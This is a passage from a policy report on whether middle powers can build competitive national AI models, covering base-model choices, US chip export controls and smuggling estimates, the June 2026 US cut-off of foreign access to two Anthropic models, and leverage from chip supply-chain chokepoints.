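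India, Japan and Germany are training models from scratch and aiming at the frontier, but none has reached it. CNAS judges that every from-scratch model in its index lags far behind. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Parameter counts are a poor measure of ability, but a fortyfold difference suggests that these models were built with fewer resources.

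### Built from scratch or on a foreign base

A minority of the projects building models train one from scratch. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 that did, out of roughly 63, or about a third. In an August commentary, it put the share at about 40 percent, perhaps because it classified projects differently if they also adapted existing models or didn't disclose their method. The number of projects training from scratch has more than doubled since the end of 2024.

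Most of the others take an open-weight model and train it further on local data, which costs far less. Of the 25 projects that name their starting point, 14 used a model from Meta's Llama family, including Taiwan's TAIDE, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT. Mistral and Google's Gemma come next. Mistral has a wider influence here than would be expected from its test scores, since Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have all built on its models. But no new project chose one between Poland's in February 2025 and the end of that year.

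Publicly funded models were rarely built on Chinese base models before 2025, but models in six countries now are. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

An adapted model gets most of its general ability from its base, so a high score would be weak evidence that the country could train a frontier model. The base also falls further behind the frontier as newer models are released. By Raschka's measure, the largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024. A project that still relied on it in December 2026 would start about two and a half years behind.

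Governments also can't count on a steady supply of new open models to build on. Meta has said its newer Muse Spark model isn't suitable for open release in its current form, after safety reviews found high-risk chemical and biological capabilities. Alibaba has hinted that it may become less open with Qwen. This uncertainty is one reason more countries are training their own models.

### What a weaker model is good for

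Switzerland's Apertus is the most persuasive example of a national model that is useful without being close to the frontier. Its developers trained it from scratch, and the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Ticino can run the model without sending its documents to a foreign company.

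This was a fairly easy comparison for Apertus, though, because Llama Scout dates from April 2025 and Ticino had adapted Apertus to the job. A harder test would be against a current Qwen or Mistral model fine-tuned on the same documents, but CNAS doesn't report one. Confidentiality doesn't require a Swiss model either, because the canton could run a Chinese or American open-weight model on the same machines.

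Unlike most of its rivals, Apertus comes with a full account of how it was made. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives it 89 out of 100, the joint highest score, with full marks for sharing its training data. Two earlier Emirati models, K2-V2 and K2 Think V2, have the same score. Anyone can inspect what went into these models, which open weights alone don't allow. This helps with copyright questions and makes it easier to look for tampering, so a ministry that worries about hidden backdoors in a Chinese model has a reason to accept a weaker model whose origins it can check.

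However, a government could get the same benefit without training its own model. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, share the top score for openness and are free to download. Switzerland would still gain from choosing the languages and data itself, and from having people who know how to train the next version. Those are good reasons for a programme like Apertus, but they are unrelated to reaching the frontier.

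The same objection applies more strongly to South Korea's models. Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August (Willison, 2026). That was five points more than Motif 3 and 17 more than A.X K2, which has 25 times as many parameters and so needs far more memory. A patch to the index that month had raised scores slightly, and the five-point lead over Motif 3 may disappear when the tests next change. Qwen's lead over the three models that South Korea chose to keep is too large to explain that way. For general work in English, a South Korean company had little reason to prefer any of them to Qwen, which was free and ran on much cheaper hardware.

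The comparison with foreign models could come out differently in Korean. SK Telecom's model did especially well on the Korean-language part of the national benchmark, and large commercial services already use it. The company has also supplied A.X K1 for defence applications. But the published results cover only the four competing teams, so they don't show whether the Korean models are better for South Korean users than foreign ones. The ministry could find out by running Qwen and Kimi through the same benchmark. A few points' advantage in Korean would probably justify the modest cost so far. If the foreign models scored higher in Korean too, the case for the project would rest on trust, training experience and insurance.

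To quantify the insurance argument, suppose American and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights in December 2026. Everyone could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would fall a day further behind the frontier every day. A national developer that consistently released models seven months behind the frontier would overtake Kimi K3.1 Pro after about four months. If a flat budget made that developer's lag grow by 0.55 years a year, as in the base case of the cost estimate, overtaking it would take about nine months.

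For a developer that starts 18 months behind, the same calculation gives 15 months with a steady lag and nearly three years with a growing one. The insurance is therefore worth much more to a country that already trains fairly strong models than to one with a small programme. A country with a small programme might do better to download the best open models while they are available and spend its money on people who can adapt and run them.

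## What export controls and the June 2026 cut-off show

A government that relies on downloaded or rented models assumes that nobody will cut off the supply. Two episodes give some evidence of how safe that assumption is. Since October 2022 the United States has limited the chips that China can buy, and for 18 days in June 2026 it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models. China has stayed within months of the leaders with roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, but few middle powers could do the same. The June order showed that the United States will cut off its allies. There is much weaker evidence that governments spent more as a result.

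### China's compute under the controls

The United States put Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, on a trade blacklist in 2019. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China then imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, before Washington required licences for it too in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. Measured by peak speed, the imported H20s were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, at roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. Peak speed understates how useful the H20 is for running finished models, but Chinese buyers still paid a lot for the computing power they got.

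They also smuggled chips, and Epoch AI estimated how many in two ways. First, it collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that investigators detect about 25 percent of the trade (range 10 to 80 percent). Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by each vendor's yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips) and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors.

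Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the export end and 700,000 for the Chinese end. Combining the two gives Epoch AI's overall median of 660,000.

The estimate from the export end depends heavily on the detection rate, since a 10 percent rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent rate. It also rests on very few cases, two of which account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged diversions. In the larger one, the US Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The newsletter ChinaTalk reached a similar figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents, but both estimates build on the same earlier CNAS model of the grey market, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would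 provide.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled. That was 8 to 12 percent of the world total, depending on which of Epoch AI's totals one uses. The customs data give China a smaller share than the older cluster data did, but the two methods count different things, so it is hard to say how the share has changed under the controls.

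Huawei's output is a better guide to what would happen without imports. It is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, so if Nvidia supplies about 60 percent of the world's new compute, Huawei adds less than 2.5 percent. If China depended on Huawei alone, its share of the world's compute would gradually fall towards that level.

The controls made compute scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting it off. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allow and the smuggling estimate leaves out. Nobody can observe what these companies would have built with unlimited chips, so their current lag doesn't show how much the controls slowed them. But developers in a country with about a tenth of the world's AI compute can evidently stay three or four months behind on the public indices, and perhaps eight to ten on private tests.

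### How much of the catch-up is distillation

American officials say much of China's progress is copied. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about "unauthorized distillation campaigns" by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to a Reuters story summarised by Claw Times. In September three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cited an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

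Both descriptions could be accurate. If distillation triples the value of a follower's compute, which is a guess, the earlier cost estimate implies that it shortens the follower's lag by about six months. Without distillation, the best Chinese models might then be nine months behind instead of three. Distillation would therefore be very important, but a developer nine months behind with so much less compute would still be doing well. The dispute will probably stay unresolved until Chinese developers lose access to American models for long enough to affect a new generation of models.

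Middle powers would find this method harder to use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using model outputs to build competitors, and a government that wants American chips has more to lose from a dispute over those terms. A developer could learn from Chinese open-weight models instead, as the Emirati team behind K2-Think did. But the State Department's cable also warned about the risks of using models distilled from American ones, and was partly intended to prepare for possible "follow-up and outreach". Washington may come to object to national models built on Chinese ones.

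### Why few countries could do the same

China's record is less encouraging for middle powers than it first looks. Several of them could afford a developer the size of MiniMax or Z.ai, but China's compute is small only compared with America's. At the end of 2025 China had 1.9 million H100-equivalents, about nine times what the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi will hold. Even without the smuggled chips, it had about 1.2 million.

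China also has many developers, and its lag is measured by whichever one is ahead. Suppose each developer has a 20 percent chance of getting within four months of the leaders in a given generation. If those chances were independent, a country with six developers would have about a 74 percent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74). Chinese companies' chances aren't independent, because the companies learn from each other's published models, but this learning helps all of them. South Korea began its tournament with five teams, though each had far less compute.

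A Chinese developer can also sell to a very large domestic market, and that revenue helps pay for its next model. Mistral and Cohere have to win much of their business abroad, often against American companies with better models.

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, and Epoch AI describes a robust market for them. South Korea or the United Arab Emirates couldn't tolerate their companies smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and still expect export licences.

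Talent may be the easiest of these gaps to narrow. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in 2025 alone. Some of those who no longer move there could work for European or Korean developers, although the leading American companies still pay far more. Most middle powers also have an advantage over China because they can legally buy Nvidia's best chips. But their access depends on American permission, and the terms have changed several times since the start of 2025.

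### What allies had to accept for chips

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to chips, countries under an arms embargo faced a near-total ban, and a middle tier of all other countries could import only a capped amount of computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allies in the middle tier were among the framework's critics.

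The framework also put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models if the company's later disclosure is right.

The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before the caps and its other main obligations took effect, saying that it had "stifled American innovation". The episode therefore can't show how the caps would have affected investment, but it did show governments in the middle tier that good relations with Washington didn't guarantee them chips.

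Washington then negotiated with the Gulf states individually. Under a May 2025 agreement, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those they were getting at home. They also promised to align their security rules more closely with America's, to keep chips from reaching third countries. That November, G42's first large export authorisation carried security and reporting conditions.

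The investment condition limits what the Emirates can gain relative to the United States. If the American data centres would not otherwise exist, every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi adds at least a gigawatt in America, and the gap between the two countries doesn't shrink. The Emirates could still gain relative to other countries. Other governments can estimate from the Emirates' experience roughly how much they would have to invest in the United States to get American chips, though few have a sovereign wealth fund large enough to do it.

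### The 18 days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, wherever they were. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

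Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, and later said several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones.

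On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. It applied only to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce dropped the requirement for both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

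### Why lawyers found the order new

For the June 2026 cut-off, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public notice or comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The cut-off was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

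Such access may not be an export. When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members didn't think existing law covered it.

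The government could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, since it lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as exporting the source code.

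Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But that argument covers particular answers, whereas the letter covered all foreign use of the models. The letter's scope was also new, because Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but applied it to every foreign person.

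A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. The legal doubts give foreign governments little reassurance, because an order can cause harm long before a court rules on it.

### How much the cut-off reveals about dependence

Being a US ally evidently did not secure early access. Britain asked for an exemption, and officials in Washington told it there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. When Commerce exempted some trusted partners nine days later, Anthropic described those it could serve as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

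More data centres at home would not have helped, because no foreign site could have run the models without the weights. Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Hosting alone would not have solved the problem either, because the order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States.

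The cut-off was a mild test, though, of how a country would cope with losing access to American models. The British MP Al Carns pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but it had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have built much around it. They could still use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's, so they lost only the advantage Fable 5 had over those models, for less than three weeks. The events of June don't show how a country would cope with a year-long ban on every American model, which would be a far harder test.

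American users lost both models on the same evening as everyone else, so the order put foreigners at a disadvantage to them only between 26 and 30 June, and only for Mythos 5. OpenAI's release of its next models on 26 June may be a better guide to the future. At the government's request, OpenAI gave them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Foreign customers had to wait, and Commerce didn't need to issue an order.

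### Statements and budgets

Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe responded to the cut-off by saying that others can unplug any infrastructure they control (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and said France would increase funding for its own AI industry (AP report in Newsday, 2026). Putting the main announcements in order helps show whether money followed.

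| Date in 2026 | Announcement | Amount | Could the order have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | British Sovereign AI fund | £500 million | No, it came two months earlier |
| 3 June | EU technological sovereignty package | €422 billion target over ten years | No, it came nine days earlier |
| 16 June | French AI funding under France 2030 | €655 million | Possibly, but planning probably began earlier |
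| 17 June | Macron's promise of more French funding | None given | Yes, but it was a statement |
| July | Tender for the EU gigafactories | Part of a €20 billion plan | Unlikely, the plan dates from February 2025 |

Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026) describes the British fund, and Canada announced its own plans the same month. The EU package is by far the largest, but the European Commission hadn't settled how to finance it. The package includes a proposal to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growth of 17 to 25 percent a year. The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold last year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because newer chips do more work in the same building, but the plan looks too slow to raise Europe's share.

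France's €655 million is the most likely response to the order. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced it four days after the letter and said that France could not accept new strategic dependencies in digital technology, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). But the money belongs to an existing investment plan, the announcement came on the eve of a large technology fair in Paris, and four days is little time to put together a spending programme. The announcement also included a chatbot for about a million state employees. €655 million was then worth about $760 million, or roughly nine hours of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026.

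The growth of the CNAS index by August can't settle the question either, because governments launched many of the new projects in the first half of the year, and most of that period came before the order. In December, Macron was still calling for faster investment (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026).

The order could still affect government spending later. Governments usually set budgets once a year, so national budgets for 2027 would be the first fair test. Europe's decision to build its own satellite navigation system suggests that just the possibility of losing access can eventually lead governments to spend a lot. So far, the order has clearly changed what politicians say about AI, but there is little evidence that it has affected spending.

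### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

Washington's strategy is to have allies build their AI on American technology. At the Delhi summit in February, it offered them what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "sovereign AI technologies". Its main coalition is Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative launched in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and India, and members get access to shared investment opportunities.

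The June order made this harder to sell. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* criticised the administration for blindsiding allies and trading partners. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

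Governments stayed aligned with the United States, however. On 25 June, while both models were still switched off, the United States announced an expansion of Pax Silica (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). That month, 35 countries signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement". The statement is symbolic and required little of them, but signing it hardly suggests that they were rushing to break with the United States.

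In August Reuters described a draft State Department letter telling those 35 countries that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), makes clear that the target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping launched in July, rather than national AI programmes. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the new organisation. The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when Washington meant to send it or whether officials might still change it.

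A government can therefore spend as much as it likes on domestic AI and stay in Pax Silica, particularly if it buys American chips. Hedging between the United States and China may become harder. The same report says that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, so China could one day cut off a country that turned to its technology because of the June order.

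## Whether a place in the chip supply chain gives leverage

The United States and China can each cut off foreign users of their models, but neither can make advanced AI chips alone. American developers depend on chips that Taiwanese plants make with Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and mostly South Korean memory. Some writers therefore want middle powers to put their money into these industries instead of models, and to trade supplies for access to AI. The United States would need years to replace the most important suppliers, but no middle power is publicly known to have used its position in the supply chain to get access to AI. The United States has used these positions more than any other government, against China.

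### Who supplies what

National totals make these positions look weaker than they are. According to Evertiq (2025), the United States has 47 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, Japan 26 percent and the European Union 18 percent. In wafer fabrication, the stage where plants print circuits onto silicon discs, Taiwan has 18 percent and South Korea and Japan have 17 percent each. Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. His examples are Nvidia, with more than 85 percent of the AI chip market, and China, with 90 percent of rare-earth refining.

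Some of the individual products that AI chips require have near-monopoly suppliers. The shares in the table are common industry estimates for about 2025. The replacement times are rough guesses, based partly on how long the current suppliers took.

| Product | Main supplier | Share | When a cut-off would hurt | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | Gradually | Ten years or more |
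| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90% | Within months | Five years or more |
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | About 80% | Within months | Two to four years |
| Machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals | Tokyo Electron, Japan | About 90% | Gradually | Several years |
| The light-sensitive chemicals | Several Japanese companies | About 90% | Within months | One to three years |

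ASML took about two decades to turn EUV lithography from a research project into a machine for mass production. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and its output is only a small fraction of what the company produces in Taiwan. Memory is easier to replace because the American company Micron already makes it, though Micron would have to expand production several-fold.

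The products also differ in how quickly a cut-off would take effect. If sales of lithography machines stopped, chipmakers would keep using the ones they own, so the cut-off would mostly slow the building of new plants. Stopping maintenance would hurt chipmakers sooner. If South Korea stopped shipping memory, Nvidia couldn't finish its AI chips once stocks ran out.

China apparently can't replace foreign high-bandwidth memory within a few years, despite its large economy and heavy state support. Washington restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, including sales by South Korean companies. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could drop from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 percent by 2028. Part of that drop would come from Nvidia's growth.

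### A company's position is not its government's

The *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, covers 47 countries and territories and divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design. It counts an element as a country's position if a company headquartered there supplies it or if the work takes place on the country's territory. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies and one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing.

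A government can most easily stop work on its own soil. If a company produces abroad, the government has to rely on whatever legal authority it has over the headquarters, and the host government may object. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor its production in a country establishes government control. The difference between where companies are based and where they produce may also explain why Evertiq's figures give Japan, a country famous for chip chemicals, only 12 percent of materials and Taiwan 28 percent. A Japanese company's plant in Taiwan could count towards either country.

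Most writing on this kind of leverage draws on Farrell and Newman's (2019) theory of weaponised interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Businesses build such networks for commercial reasons. They prefer the supplier or service that already has the most customers, so a few hubs grow very large, and a single company then finds it hard to switch.

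A state can use a hub in two ways if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions capable of using that authority. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In their study, the United States and its allies together could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information but lacked the institutions to make them cut off whole countries.

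The Netherlands has a similar gap in its powers over ASML. It can refuse export licences on security grounds, and it restricted exports of some of ASML's older machines in 2023. But Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation, according to Boekestijn (2026) in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*. He also thinks the EU couldn't use its anti-coercion law, because an American refusal to supply certain AI models doesn't meet that law's definition of economic coercion.

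Farrell and Newman's theory doesn't cover ordinary markets with many sellers. Atradius, a trade-credit insurer, finds that Asian economies account for 65 percent of measured exports of AI-enabling goods. That total includes servers and routers, which buyers can often get elsewhere, so it is weak evidence of which countries could successfully threaten others.

### "Chips for frontier access"

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published an unusually explicit version of the bargaining argument. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It advises middle powers to keep supplying the United States with chips in return for continued access to its best AI, rather than build their own frontier models. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought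 admits that the threat is currently well outside what politicians would consider.

Whether such a threat works depends on what each side would lose. Let A be the cost to Washington of granting access, L the American loss if supplies stop, and p the probability, in Washington's view, that the supplier will carry out the threat. Washington does better by conceding if

p × L > A.

If access cost the United States $5 billion and a halt in supplies cost $500 billion, for example, even a 2 percent chance of a halt would be enough to justify granting access. This is the best argument for the proposal, because the loss from a halt could be enormous. If American compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a year without new AI chips would leave it at 40 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

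The United States would often have little reason to withhold AI from middle powers, since AI companies want foreign customers. In June 2026, though, American officials worried about military-intelligence users abroad, and a promise of more chips wouldn't have addressed that concern. The United States would have even more reason to withhold access if superintelligence would give it economic and military dominance, as Forethought expects. Middle powers could therefore trade chip supplies for AI access most easily while AI is an ordinary commercial product, when they have less need for such a bargain.

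The supplier also has to be willing to act after a refusal. Let S be its loss from ending sales, R the cost of American retaliation, V the value of access and q the probability that the cut-off will eventually secure it. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if

q × V > S + R.

Suppliers that stopped selling to the United States would take a very large loss, because they would be giving up most of their market. ASML's chief executive said in June that the United States buys 80 percent of advanced chips (Zafar 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*). BIS, the organisation of central banks, reports that AI companies made up 39 percent of South Korea's stock-market value in 2025. In Taiwan, AI companies' combined market value is more than twice the country's annual output.

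The Netherlands would have trouble threatening to withhold ASML's machines from the United States without hurting other countries. ASML says it sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in 2026 (Shilov, 2026), and its main customers outside China are chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. If the Netherlands refused machines only to plants in the United States, TSMC could keep making Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. If it also refused them to TSMC, it would harm Taiwan over a Dutch dispute with Washington.

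The final difficulty is making the deal last. Forethought worries that Washington might withdraw access once superintelligence made allied supplies unnecessary, and suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres in response. It is hard to see why Washington would agree to that, or how allies could be sure the switches still worked. Ordinary trade in memory or chemicals offers some protection without kill switches, because the buyer needs a new delivery every few months. That protection would disappear if AI helped the United States make these goods itself.

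Leicht reaches similar advice by a different argument. He expects AI to multiply the value of existing industry, so an American government in a close race with China would want Dutch lithography and German and Japanese factories on its side. He advises middle powers to negotiate as early as possible, since he expects the terms to worsen as AI becomes more important. His proposal relies on middle powers being useful to the United States rather than on threats, which makes it easier to adopt but leaves a government with fewer options if Washington refuses.

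### How much of the threat survives American law

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the United States can use its foreign direct product rules to require a licence for some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. ASML is particularly exposed because its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, supplies essential technology for its machines. Boekestijn concludes that ASML has a monopoly as a company, but that Europe doesn't have a complete geopolitical one.

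Forethought describes a threat to withhold ASML's machines from American customers and sell them to China. The United States can use export controls to block sales to China, but not to force ASML to sell to American customers. The Netherlands could therefore still withhold machines, though it couldn't replace the lost revenue with Chinese orders. The United States could retaliate by cutting off ASML's supply of parts from Cymer, but this would also harm the production of American companies' chips in Taiwan.

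The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would further restrict sales to China. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, allies would have 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same rules as ASML.

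ASML could lose substantial revenue if the US Congress passes the MATCH Act. China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue last year, and Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, puts the present share at around a fifth. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

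The bill also affects the most usable thing the Dutch can offer, their agreement to keep machines out of China. Boekestijn proposes a deal in which Europe gets the best American models and chips, the United States keeps its access to ASML's machines and maintenance, and both sides agree on export limits for China. Washington clearly wants those limits, but if Congress can impose them within 150 days, Washington has less reason to offer access to AI in return. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply the law, so the Dutch might still have something to negotiate over.

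### Allies, private companies and replacements

The suppliers' governments depend on the United States for much more than AI. Taiwan relies on American weapons to defend itself against China, so a Taiwanese threat to sell China its best chips would hardly be credible. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Netherlands is in NATO. Brookings expects even a cooperative project among middle powers to provoke American pressure, including conditions on chip licences, tighter rules in cloud contracts, and tariffs on semiconductors. It argues against using supply positions as threats and would prefer that both sides treat their mutual dependence as a reason for restraint.

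China might not be a safer partner. The Dutch statistics office found that the Netherlands depends heavily on China for seven of the eight raw materials most critical to its economy (Gore-Langton, 2026, *China controls key materials for Dutch chips, defence and energy*). Gallium, a metal used in chips, tops the list. When Beijing restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 to retaliate against the United States, European companies suffered too.

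A general breakdown in chip supplies would also hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI modelled a shock to Taiwanese supply and a decoupling of trade, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. Allies have a good argument for cooperation when they tell Washington that it needs them to stay ahead of China, but a disruption that slowed both countries might leave the American lead intact.

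Private ownership also makes this leverage harder to use, because ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix have contracts to honour and shareholders who would resist losing their best customers. A government could pass a law to override both, but the debate would give American buyers time to stockpile.

Buyers would also start looking for alternatives. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales to China will push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound and applies to American buyers too. Something similar happened on a small scale after Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials in 2019, during a political dispute with South Korea. South Korean companies developed other sources, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. An EUV machine is far harder to copy than a chemical, so the Dutch could expect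 to keep their monopoly for longer.

American companies are already trying to make more chips at home. Elon Musk's planned Terafab project would make chips for his companies, and the chief executive of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, expects very large orders from it. Such plants would make the United States less dependent on Taiwan but more dependent on the Netherlands, so the same change can give one country more leverage and another less.

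### The record since 2022

Middle powers have restricted chip-related supplies since 2022, but mainly to China and in line with American policy. Allen and Goldston (2025) point out in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control chokepoints, which limits what Washington can achieve alone. This has given these countries bargaining power whenever Washington asked for help, but no government is on record as demanding guaranteed access to American models in exchange.

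The closest thing to a test came on 23 June 2026, when a Dutch minister was in Washington to join Pax Silica while Anthropic's two newest models were still unavailable. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Netherlands was also lobbying against the MATCH Act that week. Dutch customers got the models back on 1 July, at the same time as everyone else. Being home to the world's only maker of EUV machines therefore didn't automatically bring the Netherlands early access. The episode doesn't show that a Dutch request for AI access would have failed, because the reported lobbying was about ASML's sales to China.

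In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 AI chips to South Korea. The buyers included Samsung and the SK group, which make the memory that Nvidia needs, and that relationship may have helped secure the deal. But these were commercial purchases, with no known threat to withhold memory and no promise about access to American models.

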